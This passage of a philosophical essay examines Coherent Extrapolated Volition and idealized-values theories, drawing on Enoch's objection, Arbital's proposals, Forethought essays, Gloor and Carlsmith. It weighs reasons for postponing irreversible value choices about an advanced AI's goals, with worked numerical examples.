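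The AI would then look for agreement. Nearly everyone would presumably want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so it should not interfere with those. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal required strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with no strong disagreement from others. Unlike majority voting, this could let a small minority block something that hurt animals if they strongly opposed it and most people had only a weak interest in it.

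One person's wishes can also conflict. Suppose a woman prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could offer her all three at once and see which she picks, or work out which she would enjoy most. It could leave the choice to her and only make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. It could also predict what she would ask for once she understood that her preferences are circular, although her answer might depend on how someone explained this to her. All of these are reasonable for a pizza. But if the conflict were between freedom and safety, these methods might lead to very different futures, and the designers would have to choose among them without an independent standard.

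Yudkowsky thinks CEV would be too hard to get right in the first very advanced AI that anyone builds. In the Arbital article's plan, that AI would instead perform a limited task that removes the immediate danger. CEV is his proposal for what to do next, and people could agree on it in advance. Even then, it would be only a starting point. Muehlhauser and crazy88 cite Tarleton's explanation that the AI would extrapolate people's wishes once and act on the result, which could include a set of goals for a superintelligent successor. A mistake in the extrapolation could therefore affect everything that follows.

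### Extrapolated wishes as what makes outcomes right

The Arbital article combines CEV with a theory about the meaning of "right". On this theory, when a person calls something right, the word refers to what that person's present mind would favour after extrapolation. If a drug in the water supply made everyone want to commit murder, murder would not become right, because our word "right" refers to what follows from the minds we have now, not the minds the drug would give us.

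The theory therefore avoids a standard objection to subjectivism, but it doesn't answer Enoch's. Suppose a town defines noon by what the mayor's watch would have shown today with a full battery. Nobody can change noon by tampering with the watch tomorrow. But if the battery was nearly flat today and the watch showed a different time, the townspeople could still ask why the hypothetical reading should count for more than the actual one. Similarly, if extrapolated wishes make outcomes right, supporters of CEV face the question of why those wishes should count for more than people's actual wishes.

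Some critics of CEV press a related dilemma:

1. The description of the extrapolation either uses normative terms or it doesn't.
2. If it does, for instance by saying that people become morally wiser, it assumes some of what it was supposed to explain.
3. If it doesn't, the extrapolation yields only a prediction about what certain imaginary people would want. We can still ask why anyone ought to act on that prediction.

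Yudkowsky's phrase about being "more the people we wished we were" avoids the circularity in step 2, because an AI could discover that someone wishes to be kinder, which is a psychological fact, without deciding whether kindness is good. The phrase is still open to the objection in step 3, since the critic can ask why this wish should have authority over the person's other wishes.

One answer to step 3 is that "right" may mean "what this extrapolation would favour". If so, asking whether the output is right is like asking whether a shape is a circle if every point on its edge is the same distance from its centre. The question can seem open to someone who recognizes circles but has never tried to define one. People can often use a word without being able to define it, so a definition can sound surprising and still be correct.

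This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the definition just because it isn't obvious, but it shows only that the definition *could* be correct. Defenders still need a reason to prefer it to definitions based on actual wishes, or on wishes extrapolated in some other way. We can support a definition of "circle" by checking that it fits everything we confidently call a circle. But Enoch has argued that fitting our verdicts isn't a good enough reason for a subjectivist to idealize.

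Defenders of CEV also answer that nearly everyone already trusts some improved versions of themselves. Hardly anybody, for example, thinks they make better ethical judgements when they haven't slept. A person could move from there to more idealized versions in small steps, approving each one in advance. Anyone who wants to make progress in ethics seems to have a reason to take at least the first few steps.

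Critics reply that people also trust many other things. Most people think their moral views should be consistent, but they also think torturing their families would be wrong, and few would say that consistency matters more. If a long chain of reasoning ended in a defence of the torture, they might sensibly reject the reasoning. A defender could say that people would value reflection more if they reflected more, but that already assumes reflection has the special authority in dispute.

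The appeal to sleep does give people a reason to want reflection, but that reason comes from what they endorse *now*. It doesn't support the claim that whatever they conclude after reflection was right all along.

### Judging other people's extrapolated wishes

People who discuss CEV often ask whether a particular person's extrapolated wishes would be good or bad. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a blog post discussed in April 2026, argues that even a dictator would probably want a world full of flourishing people if he had all the facts, time to reflect, and no need to fight to stay in power. Its reasons are that dictators have friends and people they love, and that much of their cruelty may come from what they must do to keep their position. The post doesn't assume moral realism, and it allows that people's values might diverge greatly under reflection.

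*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, posted in May 2026, is more pessimistic. One commenter there guesses that about one person in a hundred has more sadism than empathy, and that the risk of ending up with such a ruler might be nearer one in ten because cruel people are more likely to seek power. A commenter on the Putin post worries that a religious zealot might come to value hell for its own sake, as part of a just world, and still want it after losing his belief in God.

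If a person's extrapolated wishes determine what is right *for that person*, Putin's can't be wrong for Putin. So people who call them good or bad must be using another standard. They could be realists, knowingly or not, or judging Putin's wishes by their own values. The post does the latter, since its author would rather have an AI act on the author's own extrapolated values than on Putin's.

That position is consistent, but it creates a problem for an AI that serves everyone. Suppose Alice's extrapolated wishes differ from humanity's. According to the theory in the Arbital article, Alice's word "right" refers to the outcome of extrapolating Alice. Even if most other people's extrapolated selves would agree on something else, that doesn't make it right in her sense. She would need another reason to accept it, such as fairness to the others.

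### Extrapolated wishes as evidence

Muehlhauser and crazy88 treat CEV as a way to estimate value accurately enough to create what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live", not as a definition of value. This avoids Enoch's objection only if there is something for the AI to estimate. Yudkowsky, commenting on their article, compares the problem to programming a computer to play chess. Telling the computer to make "good moves" is no use. The programmer has to specify which board positions count as winning, and can then look for ways to approximate perfect play within the limits of the machine. The analogy explains why an AI needs a precise question whose answer it can approximate. But the rules of chess define winning before anyone designs the approximation, and the designers of CEV would need something that likewise defines what the AI is estimating.

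If value is independent of anyone's attitudes, idealizing people's wishes could be justified as a way to discover what is valuable, but the designers would still have to show that better-informed people get closer to the truth about value. Evolution and culture might have given people biases that thinking for longer would only make more consistent.

A comment on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* takes roughly this view. The commenter expects the extrapolated wishes of a Catholic wouldn't conflict with those of a hedonic utilitarian, who thinks pleasure is the only good. The commenter thinks Catholicism is false and that a person could keep believing it only by avoiding certain true thoughts. A process like CEV would let us investigate what is true before we act, instead of betting on one moral theory.

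The example works because Catholicism includes claims about what exists and what happened in the past. If someone disapproves of a practice only because they think God forbids it, learning that there is no God would remove their reason. But two people could agree about every fact of history, physics and psychology and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only good. The commenter would also bet against the claim that it is, but calls this a much more open question. A realist can say what would make the commenter right, while a subjectivist has to say whose attitudes would make the claim false.

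A subjectivist might say that the AI's target is what people would want after perfect extrapolation, and that CEV only approximates it. But that target consists of idealized wishes, so Enoch can still ask why those wishes should determine what is valuable. His objection now applies to the target instead of the AI's method for estimating it.

The AI could instead be looking for people's actual basic desires, as Hubin's theory would suggest. This avoids the objection but changes how the AI should interpret its results. Suppose the man who wants revenge on the Capulets gives it up in the AI's model of him. If he wanted revenge only to make his family safe, and learned that it would start a feud, the AI has found out how to give him what he really wanted. But if he wanted the Capulets to suffer for its own sake, and a thousand years of imaginary discussion made him too gentle to enjoy it, the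 modeling has changed the desire it was supposed to measure. A realist might welcome the gentler man's opinion as better evidence, but an AI looking for the actual man's basic desires should treat it as a measurement error.

The designers would also need a way to tell whether the extrapolation had worked. Arbital recommends suspicion if the AI reports that people have no coherent wish to avoid being eaten by a machine that makes paperclips. In that case, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should reconsider it. They shouldn't need a dozen attempts, because after that many, the first version to pass might only be the first whose flaws they couldn't see.

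This advice makes sense if extrapolation is a kind of measurement. People check a new thermometer in boiling water because they already know what it should read. Similarly, designers can check an extrapolation in cases where they are already confident of the right answer. But if the output of the correct procedure *makes* things right, a surprising output gives designers reason to doubt the procedure only if they have some other way of telling which procedure is correct.

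Checking against confident verdicts also gives present opinion a lot of influence. In another of Arbital's examples, the ancient Greeks look at the result of their own version of CEV before putting it into effect. They are horrified that so few people in the future die gloriously in battle, and might conclude that the procedure is broken. If they refuse to look, they avoid the temptation to overrule it, but a real error might turn their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person look at the output and answer only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing else. This limits the programmers' ability to adjust the result until they like it, but it doesn't help the person looking tell a moral discovery from a malfunction.

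Some commenters on the May 2026 post disagree similarly about Hitler. One argues that a Hitler who still hated Jews wouldn't really have undergone the extrapolation, because he would have failed to learn that his hatred wasn't giving him what he wanted. Another replies that Hitler might know everything and still enjoy feeling superior. The first commenter could be right about human psychology. But if nobody who ends up hateful counts as properly extrapolated, the claim that extrapolation cures hatred is true by definition, and gives no assurance about what an actual AI would produce.

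### Extrapolation as a fair way to decide

CEV can also be defended without any theory of value. Arbital's argument is about what the builders of a superintelligence should do if they are trying not to be jerks. If they like volcano lairs and tell the AI to give everyone one, they aren't being selfish, but they are being jerks to everyone who doesn't want one. Extrapolating only their friends' volitions would be unfair to everybody else, and giving people exactly what they ask for would let them hurt themselves with foolish requests. So the builders should have the AI do what everyone would predictably agree on if they knew what the AI knew.

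Arbital compares extrapolating everyone's wishes to settling a dispute between two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, and both would dislike splitting the difference. But they can agree to let the AI reason from the evidence, because both accept that method, though each expects it to prove him right. Similarly, people with opposed values might agree to have an AI extrapolate everyone's wishes, especially before anyone knows the result.

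Scientists who disagree about the electron's mass can each regard losing the argument as learning something, because the mass doesn't depend on what they think. According to Arbital, Alice's and Bob's wishes might still differ after extrapolation. If they do, Alice hasn't necessarily learned that she was wrong. Her reason for accepting the procedure is more like the reason for tossing a coin. She can't expect Carol and Dennis to support a plan that extrapolates only her wishes, and they may all prefer a procedure that includes everyone to a fight over who controls the AI.

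Enoch's objection doesn't apply to this justification because its supporters, like Rawls, aren't trying to explain all value at once, so they can appeal to fairness. But fairness alone supports only counting everyone, which an AI could do by giving everyone's actual wishes equal weight. To justify extrapolating those wishes, the builders must also argue that it is unkind to give people what they ask for when it will harm them. That argument covers Arbital's example of the poisoned orange juice. It is less clear that Bob would feel fairly treated if the AI overrode what he deeply cares about because a vastly smarter version of him had stopped caring about it.

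The builders also have to decide whom to count. Arbital proposes counting all living humans, including young children and people who have never heard of AI. It leaves out other mammals, partly because extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, and partly because people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. It leaves the dead to the generosity of the living. Arbital also notes that neither animals nor the dead will protest or withdraw political support. This may explain why the rule would be easy to agree on, but being unable to complain doesn't usually make it fair to exclude someone.

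A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that people would obviously agree on the rule. Some might want to weight votes by present influence, or to include everyone who has ever lived, or future generations. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights would take a great deal of influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. So fairness and keeping the peace, which both seemed to support CEV, may require different versions of it.

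The method of combining wishes can be unfair too. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning to the article, crediting Thomas Cederborg. In Nick Bostrom's original parliament, members bargain in the knowledge that if talks fail, a member chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people truly want everyone else to live in hell, that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, and that everyone else would choose heaven for all. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, the random choice is worth this much to an ordinary member:

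> 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary members would do better to give the 1% almost all of the future's resources in return for not being tortured. The result is extortion even if the members are perfectly informed and the draw gives everyone an equal chance. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out starting from a random dictator.

Arbital also considers what to do if 90% of people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and would happily create artificial people as slaves. The suggested safeguard has several steps:

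1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth.
2. It separately extrapolates those who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and asks these imaginary contributors whether the first result is too horrible to allow.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The imaginary contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

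Arbital defends step 3 as a kind of poetic justice, since anyone who thinks it is fine to impose their will on others has no good complaint when the builders do it to them. But the safeguard shows that the builders care about the beings who would suffer, as well as about treating everyone's wishes equally. They care about those beings before any extrapolation, and they design the procedure to protect them. The contributors' veto also needs a defence, since it gives people who paid for the AI a check that nobody else has.

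People who disagree about values might still reasonably prefer CEV, as a compromise, to a race in which the winner takes everything. They would choose it because they value peace, fairness and the welfare of others, and would have to defend those values by ordinary moral argument. They also couldn't tell Alice that the outcome was right merely because the procedure had produced it.

### Doing without an extrapolated self

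An AI might avoid Enoch's objection by not using extrapolated wishes. It could follow standards suited to its job, as a doctor or a judge does, and the people it affects could negotiate those standards. For example, they could require a medical AI to tell a patient the truth and respect her refusal of treatment without calculating what she would want after a thousand years of thought.

Negotiating standards avoids idealization if actual people do the negotiating and can reopen the agreement later. Idealization returns if the standards are those that *reasonable* or *fully informed* people would accept, because someone has to explain what makes these imaginary negotiators reasonable and why their agreement binds real people. And if actual people negotiate a permanent agreement, the ancient Greeks could negotiate in good faith and still commit themselves permanently to the ideal of glorious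 death in battle.

An AI could also help people pursue their present aspirations, such as becoming more patient or understanding a religion better. These aspirations belong to actual people, so the AI has a reason to help that a subjectivist can accept. But people often can't say in advance what success would look like. A woman who wants to become wiser doesn't know what a wiser person would think, and if the AI decides this for her by predicting her wiser self, it is relying on an imaginary advisor again. It could instead offer her books, criticism and new experiences, and let her judge at each stage whether she is becoming the person she hoped to be. She would then be making the judgement herself, although it might still depend on the order in which she encountered them.

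## Which reasons for postponing value choices survive

Even if Enoch is right that idealized attitudes have no authority over people merely because they are idealized, people could still have good reasons to postpone irreversible choices about values. Which reasons they have depends on whether there is an independent truth about value and, if there isn't, on what they already care about.

### If there is an independent truth

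Realists think there are facts about value that don't depend on our attitudes, so for them the case for reflecting before a choice depends on how reliably reflection improves people's judgement of those facts. Optimists often point to history, since most people now condemn slavery and the subjection of women. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn against relying on this too much. People who consider modern values an improvement were shaped by the same history that produced those values, so their approval is weak evidence. People also change their views under pressure. The Mormon Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pressing the church to end it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

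MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that finding the moral truth would be enough. The truth might be so far from what people want that they would learn it and carry on as before. If moral beliefs always motivate the people who hold them, some people might prefer not to learn it, much as they might avoid a lecture on how much to give to charity. A realist who wants to wait therefore needs evidence that people would both find the moral truth and act on it.

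### Mistakes about facts

A subjectivist can treat people's present ends as authoritative and still want to postpone value choices, because people may be wrong about how to achieve those ends. In an example from the same Forethought essay, two people disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better evidence could settle their dispute without changing what either of them cares about.

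In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide, for example, what rights AIs should have or how people should use resources in space. Some of what people lack is factual knowledge, such as whether AI systems can suffer.

Enoch's objection does not count against this reason for waiting, but the reason may justify only a short wait. If AI systems could answer most of the relevant factual questions within a few years, people with settled ends would have no reason of this kind to wait for centuries. Learning can also change what people want for its own sake, so the same period of reflection might correct some mistakes and replace some ends. Anyone deciding whether to wait has to weigh these effects against each other.

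### An illustration with numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, people can choose future A now, or reflect first and then choose between A and B. Before reflection, A seems to be worth 100 and B 20. With probability *f*, reflection exposes a factual error, such as the belief that most of the beings in A would have feelings. A is actually worth 20 and B 100 by people's present ends, so they choose B. With probability *d*, people had the facts right but their ends change. They come to value A at 20 and B at 100, and again choose B. Otherwise they still choose A.

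Finding the factual error makes waiting better by 80, whichever ends have authority. A change of ends makes waiting worse by 80 according to people's present ends and better by 80 according to their new ones. The expected advantage of waiting over choosing A now is therefore:

> 80(*f* − *d*) if present ends have authority
>
> 80(*f* + *d*) if idealized ends have authority

Suppose that *f* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.3:

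| Result of reflection | Probability | Gain from waiting, by present ends | Gain from waiting, by idealized ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error found, people choose B | 0.1 | +80 | +80 |
| Ends changed, people choose B | 0.3 | −80 | +80 |
| Nothing relevant changes, people choose A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected gain | | −16 | +32 |

So waiting is a bad idea if present ends have authority and a good one if idealized ends do. Someone unsure which is right might have a credence *p* that idealized ends have authority, and would then calculate:

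> 32*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 48*p* − 16

The expected gain from waiting is zero when *p* is 1/3. A person who thinks Enoch is probably right, but gives idealized ends a 40% chance of having authority, should wait if the delay causes no loss. If the delay causes a loss of 8, the break-even value of *p* rises to 1/2, and if the loss is more than 32, waiting isn't worth it at any credence. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith that people choose how much authority to give an idealized self could read *p* as the weight they choose.

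The break-even credence of 1/3 assumes that a gain of 80 by idealized ends is as big as a gain of 80 by present ends, but neither standard provides a way to compare the two. Waiting would break even at a credence of 1/21 if each unit on the idealized scale mattered ten times as much, and at 5/6 if it mattered a tenth as much. Whether anyone can make such comparisons is disputed. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli counts the comparison of values across moral theories among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about ordinary facts.

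Two results don't depend on the exchange rate. If factual discoveries are more likely than changes of ends, waiting is better by both standards. People could also agree in advance to act on factual discoveries but keep their present ends. In the example, waiting on these terms gains 8 by either standard, so it is better than choosing A now at every credence if the loss from delay is less than 8.

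Such an agreement would be hard to keep. People would have to distinguish factual discoveries from changes of ends, which was difficult even for Alfred and his robot dog. And anyone whose ends had changed would want to break the agreement. Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes some ways people's ends could change. People who enter a simulation to learn about kinds of pleasure might stay for centuries and forget the ideals they came with. Or they might eat candy so delicious that they would give up all their other values for more. The change might feel to them like becoming convinced of a new morality.

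### A present wish to reflect

Some people want their values to keep developing, and Hubin's theory already allows that this present desire can give them a reason to wait. But it isn't obvious why someone who rejects independent values should want to keep reflecting once it becomes uncomfortable. Carlsmith takes up this question in a later essay. If there are no independent values to describe, people need a reason other than accuracy to make their ethical views consistent.

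One of his examples is an argument in population ethics, which goes as follows with some made-up numbers:

1. A thousand people have excellent lives, each worth 100.
2. It would be better to raise each of these lives to 101 and also add nine thousand people whose lives are barely good, worth 1 each.
3. It would be better still if all ten thousand people had lives worth 12, because the total and the average would both be higher and nobody would be worse off than anybody else.
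4. If the third situation is better than the second, and the second is better than the first, then the third is better than the first.

Repeating these steps leads to the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that for any utopia there is a better world full of lives barely worth living, such as the world of slightly happy lizards that Carlsmith imagines. The argument shows that several attractive principles conflict with a preference for utopia, rather than correcting a factual mistake, so people have to decide which to give up.

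The blogger Scott Alexander responded to this argument by saying he would keep his world of five billion extremely happy people. If his principles implied something terrible, he would refuse to follow them that far. Carlsmith agrees that people who reject independent values are free to do this, but notes that slaveholders could have defended themselves in much the same way, by doing whatever seemed intuitively reasonable to them and declining to look for general principles. A subjectivist who thinks the slaveholders would have been mistaken needs to explain what they would have been mistaken about.

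A subjectivist might say that some people just want their values to be consistent, the way others want to collect stamps. In that case, consistency is only one of the things they want, which limits how long their present wish to reflect can justify waiting. If Alexander wants consistent principles but wants his utopia more, he has a reason to keep thinking only as long as his utopia is safe.

The wish may also be uncommon. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people would think the idea of open-ended reflection on what is good makes no sense, expect such reflection to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealized self undesirably alien. They imagine someone buying their partner a birthday present. After countless years of reflection, the buyer might decide that they can't justify giving their partner's interests special weight, and that the money should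 go elsewhere. Few people would cancel the present on learning that their idealized self would decide this. Hearing the idealized self's reasons might not help either. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare explaining them to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

People who do want to reflect may not get the kind of reflection they hoped for. Gloor points out in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that people often form moral convictions in response to urgent problems. Someone with unlimited time to think, in a place where nobody is poor or ill, may come to care more about perfecting utopia than about preventing disasters. Gloor leaves open whether this would be an improvement. But a person who wants to become more responsive to suffering might reasonably doubt that a long, comfortable retreat would help.

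### Undecided values and the wager on convergence

Many people have no firm view about how many people should exist or what kinds of minds would be best. Gloor's *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension* proposes replacing the broad idea of moral uncertainty with several narrower ones. One is uncertainty about what you would value after reflection. Another is having *under-defined* values, which means that your beliefs and psychology don't determine a single set of values. More time can help with the first. If your values are under-defined, there is no answer to find yet, although you may eventually form one.

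Waiting is safer for people whose values are undecided, because reflection can't overturn a conviction they don't have, but that alone doesn't make waiting useful. Someone who is indifferent between two restaurants has no reason to delay choosing. Waiting helps if new information might make the person care about the difference, or if the person wants to decide deliberately rather than leave the choice to chance. Both are more likely when the choice is permanent and affects everyone.

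But reflection may never make the choice feel less arbitrary. Gloor agrees with Carlsmith that even people with unlimited time and information would eventually have to commit to certain principles or accept that their values will remain partly undefined.

People sometimes defend waiting with a wager that is supposed to work even for those who already have firm values:

1. Different ways of reflecting carefully either converge on the same values or they don't.
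2. If they converge, people who act on their present convictions may miss out on something important.
3. If they don't converge, all the outcomes are equally good, so people who wait lose nothing.
4. So people should wait.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay about idealized values, Gloor objects to the third step. He thinks the wager works only for people whose values are still under-defined. People with firm convictions could lose something they feel is worth fighting for and get the somewhat arbitrary result of one way of reflecting. Suppose a woman has devoted her life to reducing animal suffering. Half of the reasonable ways of reflecting would strengthen her commitment, and the other half would make her care more about great art. These ways of reflecting don't converge, but she isn't indifferent between the results, and no one has shown that she should be.

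This reply seems right. The wager relies on the assumption that if no procedure is correct, every outcome is equally good. But on a subjectivist view, outcomes are good or bad for people because of what they care about, and the woman cares about animals. The third step also leaves out the ordinary harms of delay, such as the suffering of animals she could have helped in the meantime.

Gloor compares moral ideals to athletic fitness. Someone who sets out to become perfectly fit might learn that marathon runners and sprinters need different bodies, and that neither body is fitter. A person who hasn't chosen a sport loses little by trying both, but a committed marathon runner has no reason to stop training just because sprinters are fit too.

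He adds that if there is no independent moral truth, losing a firm conviction would be as bad as missing that truth would be if there is one. He argues that people care about the same things in both cases, such as preventing suffering, and that these concerns matter no less to them when others don't share them. Equal stakes would help with the problem of the exchange rate. But a realist wouldn't accept that the stakes are equal, because realists think a mistaken conviction may be worth very little, however strongly someone holds it.

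In the same comment, Gloor says that moral reflection matters to people in proportion to how likely they think it is to change their minds. But people can also dread a change they expect. The altruist in Carlsmith's example avoids the novel because she is certain it would turn her into an egoist. In the numerical example, when the probability of changed ends rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected loss from waiting, judged by present ends, doubles from 16 to 32.

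Gloor also suggests a compromise in which people reflect cautiously to fill gaps in their values while protecting the convictions they don't want to risk. The woman could stay open-minded about which animals are conscious, or how to compare a chicken's pain with a cow's, without reconsidering whether animal suffering matters. Carlsmith replied that such conservatism might be reasonable for people in general, including those who are less sure of their values.

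### Waiting for people to agree

People who disagree about values now might agree after enough reflection, which would avoid a fight over the future. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how likely it is that most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They think near-agreement wouldn't be enough, because another essay in the series argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

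They are not reassured by the fact that nearly everyone today wants health, wealth and freedom, because these things are useful for almost any purpose and people with very different ultimate ends want them. Once technology makes them abundant, the ends themselves will matter more. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which would look worse and worse to someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying many complicated preferences.

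They also compare reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and walk in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. A note in Forethought's collected essays, *Better Futures*, models reflection as random movement on a plane. The average distance between two people's views then grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long would leave them ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing pulls the views together, which an optimist about reflection would dispute.

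MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement is more likely if realism is true, because people's views might converge on the truth. On the simplest version of subjectivism, the right outcome for you is the one you prefer now, so agreement would require everyone else to come to share your current preferences, which is very unlikely. On an idealizing version, everyone might still agree if there were one objectively correct way to idealize, but like Lillehammer, they doubt that a subjectivist can accept such a standard. If people idealize themselves in whatever ways they now prefer, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect the results to match.

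Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximize total happiness, might not agree closely enough. They would still have to settle what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brains or computers produce those experiences most efficiently. Advanced technology might allow a vast range of experiences that nobody has had. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if there are no independent facts about which of these are most valuable, shared human preferences are far too weak to lead people to the same answer. They conclude that a subjectivist shouldn't expect society to converge on a view that the subjectivist would endorse.

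Some people who read drafts of Forethought's *Better Futures* replied that after reflection they would want other people's wishes to be fulfilled, particularly those of people who are now like them. That would make agreement less necessary. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that so much reflection would make both you and the other person extraordinarily different from who you are now. They compare the hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever.

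This pessimism depends heavily on how narrow the range of very good futures is. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that some subjectivists may be easy to please. A person might think the future is about as good as it could be if their family and friends live well and nothing terrible happens elsewhere. Such people don't need everyone to agree, because very different futures would satisfy them. They also have less reason to wait, except to make sure nothing terrible happens.

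MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will converge, but they recommend acting mostly as if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge under good conditions. They reason that if nobody converges, a person with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold would improve the future by only about one part in a million. If there is broad convergence, they think the same person could do more good by helping humanity survive and reach those conditions. This argument resembles the wager on convergence, but it rests on how much a person can achieve in each case, and doesn't assume that nothing matters if people fail to converge. It does require comparing the stakes with and without convergence.

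Full agreement may not be necessary if people can trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. No one has to give authority to an idealized self, because each group bargains for what it already values. Waiting could give people time to find such bargains and to build institutions that enforce them.

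Trade works less well between people who want to use all the same resources in different ways. It could also encourage extortion, since someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to get concessions from someone who does.

Waiting can also make a bargain harder to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many people today could get most of what they want from a limited supply of goods. Once they are extremely rich, they may care mainly about things they can never have enough of, such as owning more galaxies. An agreement that would satisfy almost everyone now might then satisfy hardly anyone. So people who want to wait to learn more about their values might have a reason to settle some questions about sharing resources first.

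They could make those settlements temporary. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution should lapse after nineteen years, and Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Temporary terms let people revise their choices when they learn new facts, but they also let later generations replace the founders' ends with their own. A founder who gives authority only to present ends might therefore want some terms to be permanent.
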